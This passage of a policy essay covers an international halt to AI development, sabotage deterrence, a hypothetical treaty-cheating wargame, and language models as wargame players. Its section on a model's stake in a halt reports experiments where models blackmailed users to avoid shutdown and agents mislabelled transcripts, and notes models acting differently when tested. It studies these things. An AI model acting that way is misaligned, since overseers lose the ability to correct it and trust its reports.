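Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts is supposed to last five years, and none of these changes alone would make it last that long. The exact number of months deserves little weight because it depends on what Gan assumed each country would gain or lose. The direction of the results is more believable, and it suggests that a treaty would help the pause last longer if it limited the production of new chips rather than only their use.

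A halt may be easier to negotiate but harder to keep if China has as much computing power as the US. China could demand better terms, and an American president would have less reason to count on winning. But in Gan's model, if China had equal computing power and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

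Even when a deal would benefit both countries, the model has a second stable outcome in which both race. If each expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping alone. A treaty therefore has to change both governments' expectations at about the same time.

### Threats of sabotage instead of a treaty

A country with little to offer a country leading in AI can still threaten it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power holds back from building a dangerous AI because it expects rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and end with bombing data centres.

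Mutual deterrence through threats of sabotage is attractive because it doesn't require a signed agreement. A leader who doubted every treaty might still forgo a training run if sabotage was certain to make it fail. States already have some of the necessary weapons, such as the computer code the US and Israel used to attack Iran's nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI projects are vulnerable enough for such threats to work, and that powers could maintain the arrangement carefully enough to avoid escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that, unlike an ordinary race, mutual deterrence would slow both sides down.

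For a threat of sabotage to work, a rival has to discover the project, decide to act and disable it before it succeeds. Suppose spies take three months to notice the project, leaders take one month to decide, and saboteurs need two months to disable it. Six months is fast enough if the project needs 12 months, but not if it needs 5.7, as in the second year of Gan's pause. Growth in computing power, which undermines a treaty, would also undermine the threat by shortening the time a project needs.

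Barnett and Scher call the arrangement Threat of Sabotage and are unsure whether it would be stable. An AI company's security would have to keep out criminals and terrorists but still let a foreign power spy on the company and damage its work. The victim would also learn from each attack how to stop the next one, so the attacking government might run out of methods. *Against racing to AGI* says that companies could learn to block every quieter form of sabotage, which would leave only missiles and make the situation "dangerously unstable".

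Another difference from nuclear deterrence is that there may be no way to retaliate afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two using a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

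(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π.

If *I* is negligible and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 100 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, and 900 to justify one with a 10% chance. Weapons that survive an attack make waiting safe because they lower a strike's chance of success. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is unsafe because a country that gets a controllable AGI first dominates the other completely, and one that loses control of its AGI ruins both. Sabotage has to work before the project finishes, so a government that is losing confidence in its sabotage methods has a reason to use them early.

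The rules are also less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that confrontations over superintelligence could be more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the powers would know less about where the limits lay. A red line for AI might be a certain level of hacking ability, which a rival would find harder to detect from outside than a nuclear explosion.

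MIRI's researchers have the more basic objection that deterrence addresses what rivals might do to each other with AI but doesn't make anyone's AI safe. Even if the US and China somehow stopped fearing domination by each other, their companies could still rush towards superintelligence for profit and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high under Threat of Sabotage and low under a halt.

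They suggest that countries could make the threats more stable by letting each other monitor their data centres, dismantling some of their chip factories so that a breakout takes longer, and agreeing to keep data centres out of bunkers and submarines. These steps would need much of the same trust and inspection as a treaty, and Barnett and Scher note that the result would resemble a global off switch. Threats may be more useful as a temporary substitute for a halt, or as pressure to negotiate one, than as a permanent alternative.

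### Sabotage in the games

Intelligence Rising comes closest to testing such threats. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. These attacks make such a threat more believable, but the threat had not deterred the leaders, who had kept going.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and it gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy their AI quickly amid the confusion. Cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI progress but did not stop it. The facilitators also found that building up cyber weapons, which MAIM relies on heavily, could be more destabilising than a military build-up, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

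In the AI Futures Project's second game, destroying much of the world's computing power with conventional missiles had another side effect. Taiwan suddenly mattered more because it makes most new chips, so a strike meant to end one contest could start a new one over Taiwan's factories. If Taiwan's monthly output equalled 4% of the chips in use, destroying 80% of those chips would raise that figure to 20%.

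None of this settles whether MAIM would work, because the players had not set up the system its supporters describe. The teams began without agreed red lines, a known sequence of escalating responses or an understanding of what each could see. Successful deterrence is also easy to miss in a record of games, because a team that was deterred looks like one that chose a slower research programme for its own reasons.

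Cyber Surprise, a scenario that Girven lists in RAND's "Day After" series, also could not test whether threats could keep a halt in place, because a script determines what the rival does. A better test would have a separate team running the leading project and would repeat the game under two conditions. In one, the second-placed government would announce beforehand which training run it would attack and how. In the other, it would have the same weapons but give no warning. If the leading team slowed down no more often with a clear warning than without one, that would be evidence against the idea that threats could keep a halt in place.

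## What would a wargame about suspected cheating look like?

Players who cheated in Intelligence Rising broke deals they had made during the same game. A wargame could instead give players a written treaty and a reason to suspect each other, to test whether the treaty's procedure helps them. The game below is an original illustration that nobody has played. It takes place two years after the US and China sign MIRI's draft agreement. China suspects that someone is training a banned model in a refrigerated warehouse in Arizona.

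### How quickly someone could cheat

The organisers first have to work out how long a violation would take. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a registered site that inspectors can monitor. The draft also sets three limits on training:

- A run above 10^22 FLOP needs the inspectors' approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
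- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model.

Scher and colleagues kept the 16-chip limit and the limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in their 2026 conference paper.

At 40% of an H100's full speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15. Dividing each limit by the cluster's speed gives the time a run would take:

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
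|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 160 H100s | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 1,600 H100s | 4 hours | 2 days | 18 days |

Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with less precise arithmetic and chips running at 50% of full speed. On those assumptions, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, and 1,600 chips could finish a banned run in about a week.

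The suspected cluster in the game has 1,600 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,600 would cost around $50 million. A company could afford that without its government's help, so the players can't assume that a violation in Arizona is the American government's doing.

The game's timeline would have to change for a different treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposals that set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The same 1,600 chips would need about 50 years to reach that limit, so a cheat who wanted to reach it quickly would have to hide a far larger cluster. Inspectors would be more likely to find it, but the higher limit would also let companies legally train much more capable models.

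The deadlines in the draft's complaint procedure show, before anyone plays, that it can be too slow to stop a short run. Suppose a banned run starts on day 0 and China complains on day 4. The American explanation is due by day 9. Even if the Executive Council approves an inspection that day, the US has 24 hours to grant access, so inspectors might not enter until day 10. They would be in time to interrupt an 18-day run, but not a seven-day run or a two-day run that made an existing model more dangerous, though they might still find evidence of the two-day run.

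China could save several days by skipping the complaint, because the draft lets any member with credible information request a challenge inspection directly. The organisers shouldn't point this out, since if most teams overlook the faster route, real officials might too.

If the run finished, China would have lost a chance to stop a violation, but it would probably also still have time to respond before the US gained a decisive lead. The draft's ban starts slightly below the amount of computation developers used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, so unless training methods had improved a great deal, one completed run would produce a model comparable to ones many people already have. A Chinese team that treats day 18 as its last chance might attack when it could have waited.

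### How often an alarm is wrong

The players also need to know how much to trust an alarm. Imagine that monitors watch 1,000 buildings, one of which contains a secret cluster. They have a 90% chance of raising an alarm about the guilty building and a 2% chance of raising one about each innocent building. The expected number of alarms is

(1 × 0.9) + (999 × 0.02) ≈ 21.

On average, only 0.9 of those 20.9 alarms is genuine, so any particular alarm has about a 4% chance of being genuine. An official who hears that the monitors are "90% accurate" could easily assume that the chance is 90%.

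For a cluster of this size, 90% may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably recognise data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, and that detection becomes much harder below that. At around 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs. In one test they cite, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre using more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,600 H100s would use only about two megawatts, based on the power figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). However, four data centres is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

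The number of innocent data centres matters as much as the quality of the monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are big enough to hold 1,000 H100s. If monitors watched 30,000 data centres with the same error rates, they would raise about 600 alarms, each with a 0.15% chance of being genuine.

A second source of evidence helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, alarms from two such sources about one building would be 67% likely to be genuine. But two sensors that both measure electricity could make the same mistake, so the second source should be of a different type. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblowers and chain-of-custody checks could work even if a cheater spread the work over relatively small clusters. The second piece of evidence in the game is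 therefore a supplier's record.

A refused inspection is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. If a cheating government would refuse 80% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time, a refusal raises a 4% chance of cheating to about 15%. Players may well treat the refusal as proof, so the organisers should ask them to estimate the chance of cheating before and after it.

### The teams and the hidden truth

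The game has 13 players in four teams, each with information that the others lack.

| Team | What it alone knows | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, 4 players | An informant with a mixed record says that AI chips arrived at the warehouse | A secret American project, and exposing the informant |
| US government, 4 players | Whether it has a secret project of its own, but not what every company is doing; the warehouse also stores parts for a spy satellite | Letting foreign inspectors near the satellite parts |
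| The warehouse's owners, 2 players | What is in the building | Prosecution, or losing government contracts |
| Coalition Technical Body, 3 players | How often its sensors are wrong | Another embarrassing false alarm |

Everyone knows that inspectors have already made 17 of the 20 challenge inspections that the draft allows in the US each year and found nothing. The Chinese team therefore has to decide whether to use one of the last three on this building. The satellite parts give the American team a reason to refuse an inspection even if it has done nothing wrong.

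Before each game, the organisers secretly choose one of three truths:

- **Government cheating.** American officials have ordered a banned training run in the warehouse.
- **A company acting alone.** The owners are training the model without telling the government, so the government's denials are false but sincere.
- **Sensor fault.** The warehouse has no AI chips, a faulty meter has exaggerated its use of electricity, and the informant mistook ordinary computers for AI chips.

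The players know that all three are possible but not how often the organisers use each one. If the organisers copied the real odds, about 24 games in 25 would be false alarms, and the organisers would learn little about real cheating. They should use the three truths equally often and adjust for the real odds when they interpret the results. In half the games, the warehouse should be in China, with the US as the accuser, because a procedure that works only when one country is guilty would be useless to both.

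### Three turns

On day 4, the Technical Body tells both governments that the warehouse has used large amounts of electricity day and night since the start of the week. This is typical of both data centres and refrigerated buildings. The monitors have flagged 20 other buildings in the same round. The Chinese team has an hour to decide whether to complain, request an inspection, approach the Americans privately, accuse them publicly or wait. The American team can question the owners, who may lie.

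On **day 9**, the American explanation is due if China has complained. A supplier's record shows that the owners bought far more networking equipment than a warehouse needs. In the sensor-fault version, they bought it for a different building. The organisers use the same record in every game to compare how teams react to it. If China wants an inspection, the two governments vote in the Executive Council, where either can block it. If they approve it, they also have to agree on the inspectors, because the draft lets both the accuser and the accused reject individual inspectors.

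**On day 16**, the Chinese military tells its government that a cyberattack could cut the warehouse's power, but only within the next 24 hours, and that it might also black out a nearby hospital. The Technical Body then reports an alarm at a second American building. This alarm is false in every version of the game, and the organisers use it to test whether a team that is already suspicious treats a new alarm as confirmation. If inspectors have found a training run by then, the organisers skip the cyberattack and the teams negotiate over penalties instead.

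Before the organisers reveal the truth, every player writes down how likely they think it is that someone was training a banned model, and who they think was responsible. The teams then meet to compare what they believed at each stage.

### Deciding what happens

Written rules determine the technical results. For example, inspectors who enter within a day of the request have an 80% chance of finding a real training run, but only a 40% chance if the hosts delay them for five days. A cyberattack has a 50% chance of stopping the run. These figures are invented, so the organisers should publish them before the first game and change them in some later games to see whether the conclusions depend on them. Data-centre drills modelled on the 1967 weapons test could eventually supply better figures.

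The players decide how the governments and the company react. Experts decide only what the rules don't cover, such as whether an ally joins in sanctions, and they write down their reasons. Teams that want to hide a training run can choose to deny, delay or move the work. The organisers don't ask them how they would conceal it, because the game is about how people respond to doubt and a detailed record of concealment methods might help someone cheat in reality.

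### Agreed and improvised responses

The draft sets deadlines for the early steps of a dispute but says little about what to do once the two governments disagree. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave the response to a detected violation for others to work out. Half the groups in the game therefore play with the draft as written and improvise when they reach a deadlock. The other half have an agreed ladder of responses, which adds a rule to each step:

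| Step | The draft | The added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days | Nobody may remove equipment or records from the building in the meantime |
| Challenge inspection | Needs the consent of both governments, then access within 24 hours | If either government blocks it, the building's power stays off until they agree |
| Penalties | The Council can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions | Both governments have chosen the sanctions in advance, and these begin after three days of refusal |
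| Sabotage or attack | A last resort that requires "credible evidence" | The attacker needs two independent sources and must give 24 hours' warning |

The rule about power extends an existing rule that owners of registered sites must switch off their chips if the Technical Body can't tell what the chips are doing. Applying it to a suspected site would let the US protect its satellite parts without letting a training run continue. It would also let China close American buildings by making doubtful complaints, so the organisers should watch for that.

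The draft already has some safeguards on the use of force. The attacker must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and other members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. But an attacker with a seat on the Council could presumably block any finding against itself in the review afterwards. A blackout at the hospital would be a good test of whether the American team keeps the promise not to retaliate.

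A ladder should save time, because nobody has to invent a response during the crisis. It should also make each side's actions easier for the other to interpret. But players who have climbed three steps might take the fourth because it comes next, so a ladder could make force more likely, as NATO's plan may have done in Proud Prophet.

Some games should also use a different voting rule. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a simple majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection, so the accused would need allies to stop one. Inspections are even harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's challenge inspections. They go ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's council votes against them within 12 hours. Yet as of 2021, no member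 had ever requested a challenge inspection, so changing the voting rule may achieve little if governments are unwilling to request inspections.

### What to record

Notetakers should record four results in every game:

- **Time to decision:** the number of game days from the first alarm to the first formal step, and from there to the moment when inspectors enter or the power goes off.
- **Wrongful accusations:** public accusations in the sensor-fault games. The organisers should count separately the games in which China blames the American government for what a company did.
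- **Missed violations:** banned runs that finish before anyone stops them.
- **Use of force:** any sabotage or attack, along with the attackers' own estimate of how likely it was that they were right.

A team that never accuses anyone will make no wrongful accusations but miss every violation, so the rates of these two errors are only useful together. Organisers also have to correct for making cheating far more common in the games than it would be in reality. If Chinese teams publicly accused the US in 10% of the sensor-fault games, and each round of real monitoring produced 20 false alarms, there would be about two wrongful accusations per round. If teams attacked in only 1% of those games, the two countries could expect two or three attacks a year on buildings where no cheating had taken place, at the same false-alarm rate and with one round of monitoring a month.

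### Results that would change the treaty

The designers should decide before the first game what results would persuade them to change the draft. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for setting numerical targets. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group gave the International Atomic Energy Agency provisional guidelines in 1977 for how much missing material matters, how quickly inspectors should detect the loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The draft's FLOP limits already set the AI equivalent of the first number, and the designers could use the game to choose the other three.

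| What happens in the games | What the designers could change |
|---|---|
| Innocent American teams often block the inspection | Let inspectors see the suspicious equipment without seeing everything else in the building, or replace the consensus rule |
| Inspectors usually arrive after the run has ended | Shorten the five-day deadline, or tell members to request an inspection immediately |
| Chinese teams save their last inspections for a better case | Raise the limit of 20, or require a second source before an inspection so that fewer go to waste |
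| Teams attack innocent buildings | Define "credible evidence", and require more of it |
| China punishes the American government for a company's violation | Add a joint investigation, and protect a government that quickly stops the company |
| Groups with the ladder decide no faster, or attack more often | Drop or rewrite the added rules |

One game of each version would not be enough to justify any of these changes, because a single cautious or reckless player could decide the result.

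The treaty shouldn't have to catch every violation. In Gan's main example, monitoring can deter a secret project at the start of a pause with only a 32% chance of catching it in time, because getting caught would restart the race. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country in the example would pay for. A designer might accept many missed violations in the games if they trust both governments to weigh the odds, but should accept far fewer if they worry about a reckless leader or a company that doesn't care what happens to the treaty.

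## Can AI models stand in for human players?

The warehouse game would need more players than any government is likely to lend. Three hidden truths, two possible host countries and two versions of the treaty make 12 combinations. Playing each one ten times, with 13 new players each time, would take 1,560 people, and testing a second voting rule would double that. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an essay by a wargame designer, says that human games usually get one or two runs with a single group, while AI models can play a scenario thousands of times. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that wargames are costly and opaque, and that AI tools could let academics and ordinary citizens take part. Such tools would be useful to campaigners for a halt, who can rarely get a roomful of officials to play.

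### Models as players and umpires

A language model can play any game that organisers can put into words. They give it a role, such as the head of China's government, along with a briefing and a record of earlier turns. The model then picks a move from a menu or writes its own. Written rules, a person or another model determines what happens, and the software adds the result to each player's record before the next turn.

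*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which models, people or both can handle every stage of a game. One of its first demonstrations was an exercise on responding to an AI incident. The CIA has since tried it with In-Q-Tel, a firm that develops technology for US intelligence agencies. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which people play alongside or against simulated characters.

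A model that umpires badly does more harm than one that plays badly, because it distorts the scenario for every team rather than one team's choices. If the same model does both jobs, its mistakes as umpire can confirm its mistakes as a player. For example, if it overrates satellite surveillance, its Chinese team will trust a satellite alarm about the warehouse, and its umpire will then rule that the alarm was right.

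### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received descriptions of them without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and it told only that model about the change.

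Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, were fired in 95% of the games, and 76% included threats of strategic nuclear attack. The rates for individual models are lower because they count one side at a time:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
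| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. Both of its all-out wars came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, and it did so by the fourth turn of one game.

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its matches, whereas without a deadline it used them 17% of the time and lost to every rival. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that included them. Still, a deadline could have a similar effect in the warehouse game, where the Chinese team has only 24 hours to launch its cyberattack. A model might wait until day 16 and then attack because the window was closing. Organisers would also need to run the game without the deadline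 before they could attribute the attack to the treaty.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. A halt depends on concessions, such as letting a rival's inspectors into a building full of satellite parts, so players who never concede could make almost any treaty look hopeless.

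### Where the escalation comes from

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, so a game without people provides data only about the models. They also suggest that the models escalate because companies train them on published writing, and published writing about nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to end a war or live with a defeat.

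Payne's claims are more careful than the headlines about them. He presents the games mainly as a study of how models reason, and says such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Panda and Reddie's objection therefore applies mostly to people who read the 95% as a forecast.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) is a reply to Panda and Reddie by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal little about how people would fight a war. But they expect people and AI systems to make strategic decisions together in future, which would make the models' behaviour worth studying for its own sake.

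League and Dawson also doubt that training data explains the escalation. They ran a crisis between two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute and let the model players set their own aims. The two sides demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. In the second version, one side had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models started using nuclear weapons.

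This suggests that the goal matters, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs also wrote their own moves as well as choosing their own goals. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only those two features. Both explanations may be right, since an order to win could bring out habits that a model learned from books about deterrence. Payne's game encouraged competition because every match had a winner.

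The wording of a model's goal could decide the outcome of a game about a halt. A model playing the American team might refuse an inspection if its orders were to "protect the country's lead in AI", but accept it if they were to "keep the treaty alive". Organisers should publish each model's instructions and repeat the game with different ones, because critics of the result would want to check the instructions first.

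### A model plays Russia

A test at George Mason University produced almost the opposite behaviour. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, escorted by naval ships, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

The model put pressure on its opponents. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil, and staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The NATO players split over whether to press on or hold back. Such a model could be useful in a halt exercise. For example, it could invent plausible legal excuses for refusing an inspection, to test whether the other side's allies stay united.

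The model was less convincing as Vladimir Putin. Four experts on Russia reviewed the game, and their feedback was that the model behaved too rationally. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of wounded pride, and it kept raising the pressure in small steps whatever NATO did. This was partly because the prompt penalised escalation and gave no guidance on Putin's personality. The model also made factual errors. It based a "safety zone" on a maritime convention that contains no such provision, an error the Latvian representative noticed during play, and it offered Poland better terms for gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

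No human team played Russia in the same crisis, so it is impossible to tell whether people would have done better. Wolfe's model and Payne's models also had different scenarios and instructions. But changing the set-up can apparently make a model opponent warlike or cautious, which is a good reason not to treat either behavior as a prediction.

### Models and people in the same game

Early comparisons suggested that models were more aggressive than people. A 2024 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that all five models in one wargame escalated, in some cases to nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the US and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Both studies used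 models that are long out of date.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., March 2026) tested six models in four geopolitical crisis scenarios and compared the results with those of human players. In each round, the models chose from a set of actions and justified their choice. Their decisions were close to the human ones at first but diverged in later rounds. Their explanations emphasised stability and cooperation and included little reasoning about how to outmanoeuvre an opponent.

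This pattern is a problem for using models to test a halt. A model is most likely to resemble a person in the opening decision of the warehouse game, whether to complain or wait, but the treaty's hardest test comes later, after a blocked inspection and a second alarm. A model that reasons little about how to outwit its opponent may also be a poor choice to play a cheater.

Models can match people on average and still be poor substitutes for any one person. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports this for games in which networks of players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate. An average may be enough for studying a large population, but a halt could depend on two presidents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises research showing that models become more deterministic as they become more capable. Repeated runs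 of a wargame might therefore all play out in much the same way.

League and Dawson compare this problem to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which weighing the steak again won't reveal. Suppose that real leaders would order a halt in 30% of crises like the one in a game, and that a model does so in 60%. A thousand runs would measure the model's rate to within about 3 percentage points, but as an estimate of what leaders would do, it would still be about 30 points too high. Ten games with people who behaved like real leaders would have a standard error of about 14 points, so they would usually give a closer estimate. However, the human players in most exercises are not presidents, which reduces their advantage over models by an unknown amount.

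Organisers can check for bias in a model's play by comparing several models with each other and with people. Few have made the comparison with people. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models bargain over Greenland, acknowledges that no humans had played the same game.

Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. There is no past AI halt for a model to repeat, but the model might draw on the Cold War and treat a data centre like a missile silo.

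Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace people in matrix games, where players make moves by arguing for what should happen next. People arrive with grudges and favourites, and they forget things. Organisers could write a grudge or a bad memory into a prompt, but they would need to know what real leaders forget, and Cohen is unsure what people tend to forget, or how much. Doubting that models will ever replace people is a strong position when the technology changes so quickly, but making models more capable would not by itself make them forget as people do.

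### Five failures and a safety case

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that AI isn't ready for strategic conflicts and names five ways in which an open-ended wargame with language models can fail. The warehouse game can illustrate each of them:

| Failure | How it might look in the warehouse game |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | An official who already wants to attack the warehouse cites the game as if it had made the decision |
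| Adjudication opacity | The umpire model rules that inspectors found nothing, and nobody can work out why |
| Role collapse | The models playing Washington and Beijing drift into the same voice, that of a reasonable policy analyst |
| Escalation through adjudication | China cuts the power, and the umpire adds 40 deaths at the hospital and a furious American public, which no player chose |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Every team picks familiar options, and nobody thinks of the unusual offer that might have ended the dispute |

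The last failure undermines Schelling's main argument for games, which is that an opponent will think of things the designer could not. If one model plays every team, the opponent's ideas will be much like the player's.

Matlin concludes that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin holds that ordinary benchmarks cannot supply this evidence. Running more wargames is not enough either, because a game can expose a failure but can't show that none remain. Until a safety case exists, Matlin would use open-ended games to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions.

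For a halt, the safety case might include the exact model and instructions, a record of every ruling by the umpire, results from human teams in the same game, and the name of the person responsible for any recommendation. This is more than anyone demanded of the SIGMA games, and League and Dawson argue that the standard for AI should be human play rather than perfection. A stricter rule for models is still reasonable, because a minister can see that a game with 13 people is a small sample but may mistake 10,000 simulations for proof.

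A halt is also a bad subject for relaxing the rule. Defense One (2025) published an argument that AI is relatively safe to use in games about familiar topics, because people can cross-check the results, and most dangerous when designers build a new game about a poorly understood problem. A wargame about halting AI would be a new game, and nobody understands the problem well.

### Searching a treaty for loopholes

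Models are much more useful when people can check their answers without having to trust the model. If a model playing an AI company finds a loophole in the draft treaty, lawyers can read the treaty and see whether the loophole works. It doesn't matter whether a real executive would have thought of it first, or how often the model chose it.

For example, the draft bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. A model's output might raise the question of whether that limit applies to each round of further training or to all rounds combined, since ten permitted rounds could add up to 10^24 FLOP. If the text leaves any doubt, the drafters can add a sentence to settle it.

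Organisers could measure how well a model does this by planting ten flaws in a copy of the treaty, much as the 1967 weapons test used fakes. They would count how many of the ten it found and how many of its other suggestions were worthless. If it missed most of them, its finding no flaws in the real treaty would be weak evidence that there were none.

Models can also help compare rules. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) ran seven models under five rules about who bears the consequences of a failure, keeping everything else the same so that any change in behaviour came from the rule. The game was very simple, with three players who could not communicate. A similar test could run the warehouse game with and without the building's power rule. If the models began making false complaints to close each other's data centres, designers would know to look for that problem when people played.

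That would reserve the few available officials for the versions that most need them. Panda and Reddie recommend other supporting jobs for models, such as checking a scenario for contradictions, preparing answers to questions players might ask, and searching transcripts for moments when players' stated reasons did not match their decisions.

### A model's stake in a halt

An AI model playing a game about shutting down AI may have a stake in the result. Anthropic reports experiments in which models from several companies, including its own, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. In later experiments, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards. Both sets of experiments used artificial scenarios, but the mislabelling is a particular worry if organisers use a model to analyse their notes.

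A model that resists its own shutdown won't necessarily oppose a halt. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so the model playing the game could keep running. The bias might also favour a halt, if a company has trained its model to sound cautious about AI. A model may also answer differently if it can tell it is being assessed. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such an effect for judgements about war.

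Payne, Wolfe, League and Dawson, and Solopova and colleagues did not measure whether models lean for or against a halt, because their games were about other conflicts. Organisers could measure it by writing two versions of the warehouse game. In one, the suspected violation is a banned training run. In the other, it is a banned chemical weapons plant, with the same evidence, deadlines and costs. People may also treat AI and chemical weapons differently, so human teams should play both versions. The bias is then

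(*M*₁ − *M*₂) − (*H*₁ − *H*₂),

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are how often the models order a shutdown in the AI and chemical versions, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the same figures for people. If models shut down the building in 50% of the AI games and 70% of the chemical ones, and people do so in 60% and 65%, the result is −15 percentage points. The models would be 15 points more reluctant to stop AI than the human results would lead anyone to expect. Running the AI version again with a treaty that switches off existing models, including the one playing, would help show whether self-preservation had anything to do with it.

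## How far can the results be trusted, and do governments act on them?

Games with AI players are usually judged against games with human players, but games with human players can mislead too. Designers may build the answer into the game, organisers may overrule the players, and audiences may mistake a gripping story for a forecast. Most of the remedies are simple, but they tend to cost money or embarrass someone.

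### Assumptions that decide the outcome

In 2001 the US military's Joint Forces Command ran an exercise called Unified Vision to test new ideas about warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played a hostile regional power with 21 deeply buried ballistic missiles. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that the umpires told Van Riper the US had destroyed all 21. The American team had never known where the missiles were, but the umpires assumed that future American sensors would find them. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its ideas.

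The exercise could not show whether the sensors would work, because the organisers had already decided they would. An exercise on a halt would have the same flaw if its umpires assumed inspectors find every hidden chip. Organisers can guard against this by publishing such assumptions beforehand and varying them between games, as in the warehouse game.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

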